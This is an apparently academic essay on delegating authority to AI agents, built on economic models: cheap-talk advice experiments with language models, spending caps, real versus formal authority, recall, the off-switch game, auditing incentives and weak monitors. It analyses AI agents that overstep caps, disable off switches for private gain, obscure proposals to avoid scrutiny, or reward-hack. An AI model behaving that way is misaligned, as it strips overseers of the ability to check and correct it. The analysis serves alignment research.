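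At any moment, though, the messages revealed a lot about θ. Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium, so advice was worth more than the formula implies. But the principal has to keep up with changes in the adviser's language. If she learned it last month and it has since drifted upward by 0.2, following it adds 0.04 to her loss on each decision. Calvano and colleagues suspect that communication would become less informative if the principal learned more slowly than the adviser. A person using a frequently updated AI product may well be in that position.

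Their results for an unbiased adviser also qualify the earlier conclusion that a principal gains nothing by delegating to an agent with b = 0. In 1,000 simulated runs from each of two starting points, with 21 possible values of θ, the learning adviser always delivered at least 98% of the value of full honesty but never all of it. In the worst run, the principal would lose about 0.002 per decision. This loss, which comes from the way the agent learned, is a small reason to delegate to a perfectly aligned agent.

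Both groups use nearly the same learning rule for the adviser but disagree about whether it reaches equilibrium. Whether an adviser plays near equilibrium therefore depends partly on who receives the advice. A developer who shows that an adviser does so with one kind of user, or with a simulated user, hasn't shown that it will with others.

### Language models as advisers

Language models learn mostly from text and from ratings of their answers, and few have been trained to play this game for rewards. *Truthful AI Advisors* tested eight of them as senders, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received a value of θ, a bias and the payoff rule, and wrote a short message. A statistical program then estimated θ from the messages.

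The next table shows how much the messages revealed, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It leaves out Llama 3.3, which often failed to follow the required format.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models overcommunicated even more than people do. They typically reported θ plus the bias. This corresponds to the second row of the running example's table if the reader knows the bias, and the third row if she doesn't. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

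These results don't show that the models avoid vagueness when it would benefit them, because the experiment didn't reward it. The program that read the messages learned to subtract any exaggeration. With a bias of 0.12, a model that revealed everything lost 0.014, while one that used the equilibrium's two intervals would have lost 0.050. *Truthful AI Advisors* acknowledges this and leaves open what the models would do if vagueness were rewarded.

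Reporting θ + b isn't quite honest. A user who takes that report at face value has in effect delegated the decision without setting a cap on the action.

Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when given a hint about how many intervals it has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The hint may only have helped the models recall a standard formula. When it gave an impossibly large number of intervals, GPT-5.5 mostly accepted it, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected it with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

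Adding one sentence to the prompt was thus enough to move some models from near-complete openness to the coarse messages of equilibrium. A principal who prefers advice to delegation because her system is unusually open is relying on behaviour that a different prompt or further training could change. If a developer rewarded a model for getting users to act in a certain way, the adviser in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations might be a better guide to its behaviour than today's language models are.

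The biases in this experiment were also assigned through instructions. A model that discloses such a bias may not disclose one it acquired in training and that nobody has described to it.

### Erratic play in repeated games

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tests whether language models act consistently when the payoffs stay the same. Pairs of models played simple games for ten rounds, choosing between actions A and B each time. In half the pairs, each model could first send the other a one-sentence, non-binding message. The study doesn't test the advice formula, because neither model had private information about the state of the world.

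Without messages, the four models switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. Independent coin flips would give at most 50%, so the switching wasn't simply random. One model, Qwen 2.5, usually alternated between A and B throughout, even in a game where A scores more points whatever the other player does. Two players who alternate together in that game average 2.5 points each per round, compared with 5 if both always choose A. In 591 of 600 Qwen pairs, both players alternated perfectly.

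With messages, switching fell to 18.9%, and the models earned more. The payoffs were identical in both conditions, and non-binding talk shouldn't change which action is better when one action always has the higher payoff. The effect also depended on the model and on the story around the game. Messages reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and increased it in five. All five presented the game as a social or team situation.

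A bias of fixed size would describe these agents poorly. However, the four models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Lorè and colleagues excluded models trained for extended reasoning. Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 also switched much less than Qwen did. The study shows that a language model can behave as if it had no stable aim, even in a simple game with an obvious best action. It gives little indication of how often the strongest current systems do so.

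### Whether AI systems have preferences to model

Delegation models describe agents by what they want. Bergemann and colleagues defend an as-if reading, on which the models can apply to an AI system whose choices are coherent, even if the system doesn't want anything. Their analogy is an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without understanding how bidders' brains produce their bids.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), cited as evidence of coherence, asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models' answers fit a single ranking of the outcomes better than smaller models' answers did. A system whose choices were entirely arbitrary would not show this regularity.

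But a model can rank described outcomes without having a bias in spending. If it must pick one of two options, it will produce an answer even if it has no preference, and small quirks in how it answers can then look like a preference. It may also say that one outcome is better without acting to bring it about. Models can behave very differently from what their understanding would suggest. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, the models that use extended reasoning correctly named both sides' ideal actions in 41 of 45 cases when asked outside the game, but they never played the equilibrium without a hint.

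The as-if defense is also limited. If an agent follows a fixed rule for how much to spend at each θ, even a bizarre one, an observer can always describe the agent as minimizing the squared distance from that rule. The description is useful only if it predicts what the agent will do in a new situation, such as under a different cap.

Suppose an agent with b = 0.1 has always been free to spend what it likes, and the principal now introduces the best cap, which is 0.9. In theory, the agent will spend 0.9 whenever it would have spent more, and the principal's loss will fall from 0.010 to 0.009. But if the agent learned in training to fall back on a default of 0.5 whenever the system refuses a request, it will spend only 0.5 on the repairs that need the most money, and her loss will rise to 0.041. The agent's behaviour before the cap fits both predictions equally well.

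Preferences alone don't produce equilibrium either. The students in Cai and Wang's experiment wanted to earn money but still didn't play the equilibrium. It also requires accurate beliefs about the other side. Bergemann and colleagues grant that present AI agents may lack sophisticated beliefs about what others believe, and they use such beliefs as a benchmark for future systems. This matters much more when several agents discipline each other than when a single agent acts under a cap, because the single agent only has to know its own preferences and what it is allowed to do.

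### From training to wider discretion

Training rewards a system for what it does in training situations, so its behaviour elsewhere depends on how it generalizes. One known risk is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a deployed system coherently pursues an unintended goal. Such a system would pass a test for coherence. Bergemann and colleagues mention goal misgeneralization as one reason a designer may be unsure of an agent's preferences.

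The simple learning algorithms are an extreme case because they store a separate estimate for every combination of situation and message. If a new value of θ appeared after training, the adviser would have only its arbitrary initial estimates for that value. Near-perfect equilibrium play on the values it was trained on would be no evidence of how it would play on the new one.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, language models applied the same rule at each level of bias, adding the bias to θ, without any practice in the game. This is some evidence that a simple pattern of behavior can carry over to new numbers. But a higher cap gives an agent new actions to choose from, and the set of actions never grew in these experiments.

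In the running example, suppose no repair in training or testing needs more than half the budget, and the agent overspends by 0.02 every time. The principal estimates b at 0.02, sets a cap of 0.98 and expects to lose 0.0004 per repair. But the agent may have learned to spend as much as it can on any repair that needs more than half the budget, and its record would look the same. Once repairs of all sizes came up, she would lose 0.037 per repair, over 90 times what she expected. A cap of 0.75 would reduce that loss to 0.011, but the record gives her no evidence for choosing it.

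The agent in this example isn't hiding anything or waiting for higher stakes. It would behave the same way in a test with larger repairs, so the principal has to include those repairs in her tests. Making the tests harder to recognize wouldn't solve the problem.

Starting with a low cap doesn't give her this information either. With a cap of 0.5, an agent with b = 0.1 spends 0.5 on every repair that needs more than 0.4, so in 60% of cases she sees the same choice and learns nothing about what the agent would do with a higher cap. The theory supplies the missing information by assuming that b is the same everywhere. Without that assumption, a good record under one cap is much weaker evidence for raising the cap than for keeping it.

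The experiments with people, algorithms and language models all found that advice becomes less informative as the bias grows, so it is reasonable to expect a better aligned system to give better advice. None of the experiments let the sender take the action itself under a cap, so they did not test delegation.

A developer could run that test fairly cheaply with simulated budgets. She would estimate an agent's bias under some caps, use the estimate to predict its spending under a higher one, and check the prediction while varying θ across the whole range the higher cap opens up. If the predictions held across several increases, she would have grounds to treat b as a stable property of the agent, at least for that kind of task. If they failed, a lower measured bias would not by itself justify a higher cap.

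## When the principal cannot check outcomes or take authority back

A developer who tests a higher spending cap with simulated budgets can watch what the agent spends, compare it with what each repair needed, and restore the old cap if the results are bad. In real use, she may not be able to do any of this. Delegation models assume that the permitted set binds the agent, that outcomes reveal how it behaved, and that the principal can withdraw authority later. Each assumption can fail while the others hold. For example, a company might have a complete record of how an agent deleted its database but no way to restore the data, or it might be able to shut an agent down within a second but never find out that it needs to.

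### When limits fail

In the running example, an agent that ignores its cap spends θ + b every time, so the principal loses b², as she would under full delegation. With b = 0.3, delegating under the best cap beats ignoring the agent if the cap fails less than about 81% of the time. With b = 0.4, the cap has to fail less than about 10% of the time. A principal who uses limits to make up for poor alignment therefore needs much more reliable limits than one whose agent is nearly aligned.

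These losses are small because an agent that escapes the cap still overspends by only b. A software agent that gets around its permissions may be able to do things unrelated to its task. In 2026, agents acted outside their authorized limits on other organizations' systems, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and an Anthropic disclosure that Anadolu Agency reported in July.

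### Formal and real authority

A principal can also lose control while every limit holds. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and an agent each try to find out what several projects are worth. If the principal succeeds, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the agent succeeds, he recommends his own favorite, and she approves it because she expects to gain from it and could easily pick a worse one herself.

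Suppose the principal's favorite project is worth 1 to her and the agent's favorite is worth 0.6 to her on average. She learns the facts half the time and he learns them 80% of the time. She chooses the project in 50% of cases, and in another 40%, when only he knows the facts, she approves his proposal. If she gets busier and learns the facts only 10% of the time, his favorite goes ahead in 72% of cases, even though he has gained no new rights. A person who approves hundreds of proposals a day from an AI system may be in the same position.

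This principal would still be worse off if she gave up the right to decide. With her original workload, she expects a payoff of 0.74 if she keeps that right and 0.58 if she hands it over, assuming that both parties work as hard as before. The difference comes from cases where both know the facts and she would have overruled the agent.

Aghion and Tirole find that a principal may want to hand over formal authority because an agent the principal cannot overrule has more reason to look for good projects. Handing it over can also make a job attractive enough for the agent to accept. The operator of an AI system has less to gain than an employer from making the system's authority irrevocable, because the operator can often set how long it searches and does not have to persuade it to take the job.

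Approving proposals without understanding them makes sense in this model only because the agent's favorite project benefits the principal on average. Aghion and Tirole also consider a case in which one project would harm her. If the agent can supply evidence she can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until he proves that his proposal isn't the harmful project. Someone who can't read code could insist on proof that a change doesn't touch the payment records. The principal's formal authority is then useful even though she can't judge the whole proposal, but only if she knows which harms to ask about.

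The agent may not want the principal to be better informed. Suppose he could share information that would make it easier for her to investigate. If she succeeds, she will choose her own favorite, which is worth 60% as much to him as his. If she fails, he has an 80% chance of getting his own favorite approved. He therefore prefers to keep quiet. If she couldn't overrule him, he would share the information, since her findings could only help him. An AI system that developers reward for getting its proposals approved might have a similar reason to make those proposals hard to examine.

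### Authority on loan

In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. She can promise not to interfere, but the subordinate's authority lasts only as long as she has reason to keep that promise.

Suppose a subordinate's initiative is worth 1 to his boss in each period, and she values a gain in the next period at 90% of the same gain now. All his future initiative is then worth 9 to her now. If overruling him would end it, she will accept a decision that leaves her 5 worse off, but will overturn one that leaves her 20 worse off. A boss who lends authority in this way will therefore let small losses stand and still step in to prevent large ones.

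Taking authority back can also hurt the principal. Aghion and Tirole describe *contingent delegation*, in which the agent can act without approval and the principal can stop him afterwards, but only by taking a large loss. Their examples include impeaching a president and removing a company's managers through a takeover. If stepping in means a loss of 3, the principal will do it to avoid a loss of 10 but not a loss of 2. The power to step in therefore protects the principal better against serious misalignment than against a small bias.

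A boss can take back authority because other people cooperate with her. When she dismisses a manager, the bank stops accepting his signature and his staff stop following his instructions. To dismiss an AI agent, she may have to cancel its credentials, stop every running copy, and find any actions it started that other systems are still carrying out.

Human delegation relies on this kind of outside support even when nobody is dismissed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's reward function to an employment contract, since neither can cover every situation. If an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and someone later puts a vase in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. He knows that a court would treat care for the employer's property as part of the deal, and that other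 people would blame him for breaking the vase. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid it.

A current language model has probably learned that it should avoid the vase, because its training text is full of such norms. But courts and norms also work by threatening people with the loss of wages, work or reputation. These threats may not influence an AI system, and a fine on its developer affects it only if the developer then retrains or restricts it. Delegation among people succeeds partly because of such sanctions, so its success is weaker evidence that delegating to AI will work than it seems.

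### What the power of recall is worth

Suppose a principal can give an agent a job for ten periods. An aligned agent raises her payoff by 1 in each period, and a misaligned one lowers it by 5. Let q be the probability that the agent is misaligned.

If misalignment becomes obvious after one period and she then takes back the agent's authority, she loses a total of 5 if the agent is misaligned. Her expected gain from delegating is 10(1 − q) − 5q, or 10 − 15q, which is positive as long as q is below two-thirds. If she can't take back the agent's authority, she loses 50 if the agent is misaligned. Her expected gain is then 10 − 60q, which is positive only if q is below one-sixth.

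An agent that the principal can recall is worth 7 to her if it has a 20% chance of being misaligned. An agent that she can't recall is worth the same if that chance is 5%. Losing the power of recall therefore hurts her as much as a fourfold increase in the probability of misalignment. This is a problem for the strong version of the proportionality claim, because she could be justified in giving both agents the same authority although one is much more likely to be misaligned.

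The speed of recall matters too.

| Periods before she recalls a misaligned agent | Highest chance of misalignment at which delegation pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 (never) | 17% |

The principal needs to be able to both detect misalignment and remove the agent. If she can't do one of these, she is in the last row of the table, however well she can do the other. Better monitoring therefore doesn't help her until she can act on what she sees.

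The principal is partly protected even if her attempt to take authority back might fail. If she has one chance to remove a misaligned agent after the first period, and the attempt works 90% of the time, delegation is worthwhile up to a 51% chance of misalignment. If it works half the time, the limit is 27%.

Recall may also do the principal more harm as people come to depend on the agent. Suppose it would lower her payoff by 15 because her staff no longer know how to do the work. Even if she detects misalignment after one period, she now gains from delegating only if the chance of misalignment is below one-third. If she detects it after eight periods, she will leave the agent in place, because two more periods of harm would lower her payoff by less than recall would.

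Taking back an agent's authority doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If a misaligned agent did damage of 1,000 in its first period, the principal could accept only about a 1% chance of misalignment, even if it could always take authority back afterwards. The example also assumes that a misaligned agent starts doing harm immediately, unlike the patient enemy that waits for higher stakes.

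The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher study a similar problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They consider whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. If people may learn more about the area's value, they have a reason to delay development even when it looks worthwhile on present evidence. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is a form of *option value*.

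Suppose the principal could wait one period and learn whether the agent is aligned, perhaps from research into how it works. If the chance of misalignment is 10%, appointing the agent irrevocably now is worth 4 to her. Waiting is worth 8.1, because she gives up one period of work but never appoints a misaligned agent. She should wait whenever the chance of misalignment is above about 2%. If she could recall the agent after one period, starting now would be worth 8.5, and she should wait only if the chance of misalignment were above one-sixth.

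When a principal can learn about an agent only by using it, option value favors a trial. With a 50% chance of misalignment, she expects to lose 2 in the first period. But if she can recall the agent afterwards, she expects to gain 2.5 over all ten periods, so the trial is worthwhile. This is a good argument for extending autonomy early in small, reversible steps, but the same reasoning counts against an early grant that she can't reverse.

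### Whether an agent would accept recall

If an agent can prevent its principal from taking authority back, the principal can do so only if the agent allows it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models when a robot would allow this. The robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure whether a particular action would be good for her. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off.

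Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that the action would gain the human 1 and a 10% chance that it would cost her 5. If the robot acts immediately, her expected gain is 0.4. If it waits and she always chooses correctly, her expected gain is 0.9, because she will stop the action whenever it is harmful. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone when it is uncertain whether the action would help her.

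That reason weakens if the human makes mistakes and the robot is confident. Suppose she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. The robot should still wait if it is 90% sure that the action is good. But if it is more than about 98% sure, it should not wait, and it will override her even though it has no aims of its own.

A bias can have the same effect. Suppose the robot also gains something for itself whenever the action goes ahead, and the human makes no mistakes. If this private gain is below 5, the robot still prefers her to stop a harmful action, so it accepts recall. If the gain is above 5, the robot does better by disabling the switch. Closer alignment can therefore make recall more reliable, but the agents a principal most needs to recall are the most likely to resist, so she needs a switch that works without their cooperation.

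Later work has questioned how reliably uncertainty keeps a robot obedient. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that programmers' errors can remove the robot's incentive to obey. If a robot is programmed to rule out any chance that a harmful action is harmful, it will learn nothing from a human's attempt to stop it.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives the AI system information that the human lacks. Even though the two share a goal and the human is perfectly rational, the best strategy sometimes has the AI system avoid being switched off. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can even make the AI system defer less. But a principal who isn't sure that an AI system shares her goal still wants the system to let her overrule it.

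Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to ensure that humans can take authority back by giving an agent separate goals in strict order of priority. Deferring to humans and keeping the off switch working come before the task, so no reward for the task can outweigh them. Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game with hidden information. Developers would still have to train a system to have these priorities, and Nayebi proves that no general procedure can verify them in an arbitrary agent that someone may have tampered with.

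### Why checking tends to decline

The power to take authority back is useful only if somebody keeps checking, and good behavior can make checking seem pointless. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this problem on the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the risk and severity of punishment. Here the offender is an AI system that answers questions, the *solver*, and a second AI system, the *auditor*, decides whether to check its answers.

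Suppose the solver gains 1 from a careless answer if it isn't caught, and does 4 worse than that if the auditor catches it. The auditor loses 1 for each check, gains 10 for catching a careless answer, and loses another 2 if the answer was good. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 25% of answers and the solver gives good answers 75% of the time. If the solver always gave good answers, the auditor would stop checking, and the solver would then have no reason to be careful.

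Suppose the developer raises the solver's penalty from 4 to 10. The auditor can deter carelessness with fewer checks, so the checking rate falls to 10%. But the share of good answers stays at 75%, because that is the share at which the auditor is indifferent about checking, and the solver's penalty doesn't affect the auditor's rewards. To raise that share, the developer has to change what the auditor earns. If catching a careless answer earned the auditor 40 instead of 10, the share of good answers would rise to about 93%.

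A principal who can commit to a checking rate can do better. With a penalty of 4, checking slightly more than 25% of answers makes a good answer the solver's best choice every time. A larger penalty lets her check less often. However, she has to keep checking even though her checks will no longer find anything wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that AI systems in training may never settle into the equilibrium. They therefore propose changing both systems' rewards as training proceeds. They tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open-weight language model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test to expose a bug. The share of responses that were wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% with changing rewards, but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards.

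This evidence is promising but limited, since each method had only one training run. On 400 tasks from a different benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one trained with a simple fixed reward. But it solved fewer tasks, because it declined to answer much more often. More importantly, the researchers could run every program against trusted tests. The experiment suggests how to keep an auditor working when somebody can establish the truth, and the truth is much harder to establish for open-ended work.

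Human users also have reasons to stop checking. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes how sensible individual choices can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two colleagues rely on each other's work, and each can check what an AI system produced for them. Each check takes effort worth 3 to the person doing it and brings a benefit worth 2 to each colleague. If both check, each gains 1. But each does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so neither checks and both gain 0.

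Hila expects this pattern to reinforce itself. People who check carefully produce less than those who don't, so they feel pressure to stop. Errors then spread, and people lose the skills needed to find them. A persistent minority of careful users might prevent this, and institutions could change the incentives through disclosure rules, audits and penalties. The argument is conceptual and has no supporting data. It also applies only when much of the harm from an unchecked error falls on other people. If checking were worth 4 to the person who did it, she would check without any rule.

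Where Hila's pattern holds, it reduces people's real authority without changing their formal authority. They can still reject anything the system produces, but they no longer know when they should. Taking authority back may also become harder, because they would have to relearn the work first.

### Using a weaker system as a monitor

Developers could hand some of the checking to an AI system they trust more than the one doing the work. Bergemann and colleagues study such a monitor in the running example. It can't see θ or do the work itself, but it knows the stronger agent's bias exactly, perhaps from reading the agent's written reasoning. The monitor may have its own bias, which the human knows.

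The human can give the monitor different amounts of power. The monitor might only approve or reject the stronger agent, with half the budget as the fallback. It might instead set a maximum or minimum for the agent's spending, or set the agent's rewards. The table shows the human's average losses when the monitor has a bias of 0.1 and the stronger agent has a bias of either 0.3 or zero. The smallest loss in each row is in bold.

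| Chance that the stronger agent is biased | Monitor approves or rejects | Monitor sets limits | Monitor sets rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **0.0045** | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | **0.0087** | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | **0.0100** |

A monitor that sets rewards can cancel the stronger agent's bias completely, but it replaces that bias with its own. The human therefore loses 0.01 whatever the stronger agent wants. This benefits the human only if the stronger agent is likely enough to be biased. When it probably isn't, the human should limit the monitor to approving or rejecting. In this example the monitor would always approve, so its bias does no harm. By the ally principle, the human should also give the monitor less power as its bias grows.

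Bergemann and colleagues then show that the human can get the ideal action every time, even without knowing the monitor's bias. The monitor reports the stronger agent's bias, and the report selects a reward schedule that cancels the reported bias. A monitor that likes high spending would want to understate the agent's bias so that some of it remained. To deter this, each schedule also rewards the stronger agent for an absurd action, such as spending 156% of the budget. The reward is just large enough to tempt the agent when the monitor has understated the agent's bias and the repair needs a lot of money. A second absurd action deters overstatement in the same way. The monitor would lose more from these actions than it could gain by misreporting, so it reports truthfully.

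The result requires a known upper bound on the monitor's bias, which determines how extreme the absurd actions must be. If the bias is at most 0.1, 156% of the budget is enough, but if it could be 0.5, about 262% is needed. The stronger agent must also respond to rewards exactly as the theory predicts, the human must be able to control those rewards, and the two systems must be unable to make a deal with each other.

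The most demanding condition is that the monitor sees the stronger agent's bias without error. Suppose the monitor honestly mistakes a bias of 0.30 for 0.28. The stronger agent will then spend 156% of the budget on the 2% of repairs that need the most money, and the human's average loss will be about 0.007. The threat of absurd actions keeps the monitor honest, but it also makes the loss from honest mistakes like this one about 17 times as large. If the schedule had no absurd actions, the loss would be only 0.0004.

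A monitor that misses a disguised bias would make larger mistakes. Rost argues that a wide gap in ability could cause this failure and others. Weak monitors can still be useful without meeting the ideal conditions. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a second model criticized a model's work before an AI judge set the reward. This reduced *reward hacking*, which means earning rewards without doing the task as intended.

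### Building checks and recall before extending autonomy

Defenders of the proportionality claim can reply that these problems are reasons to build checks and recall first, then extend autonomy as alignment improves. The ten-period example partly supports this reply, because the principal's expected gain rises as the chance of misalignment falls, with or without recall, which is the weak version of the claim. Quick recall also lets her try out agents she knows little about and learn which deserve more authority.

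Alignment matters less when the principal can recall the agent. Reducing the chance of misalignment from 20% to 10% is worth 1.5 to her if she can recall the agent after one period, and 6 if she never can. Alignment therefore matters most when nobody can withdraw the authority granted. For example, once a model's weights are published, other people can keep copies and run them as they like. The principal also can't learn from a reversible trial of the full grant in such cases, so she needs strong evidence of alignment when it is hardest to get.

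The reply also assumes that principals will keep checking agents and remain able to take authority back as autonomy grows. Models of auditing and delegation give reasons to doubt this. Auditors who find nothing check less, overloaded principals approve more, and people who no longer do a job forget how to do it. An agent's good performance can cause all three. Checks also cost money, so a company that pays for them may lose business to one that doesn't, unless customers or regulators require both to pay.

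Developers would therefore have to test recall repeatedly, as well as alignment. A company could withdraw an agent's authority for a day, without warning, to see whether its staff can do the work. If the loss from recalling the agent has risen from zero to 15 since the last test, the highest acceptable chance of misalignment has fallen from two-thirds to one-third. The company might then have to reduce the agent's autonomy or retrain its staff, even if the agent is as well aligned as before.
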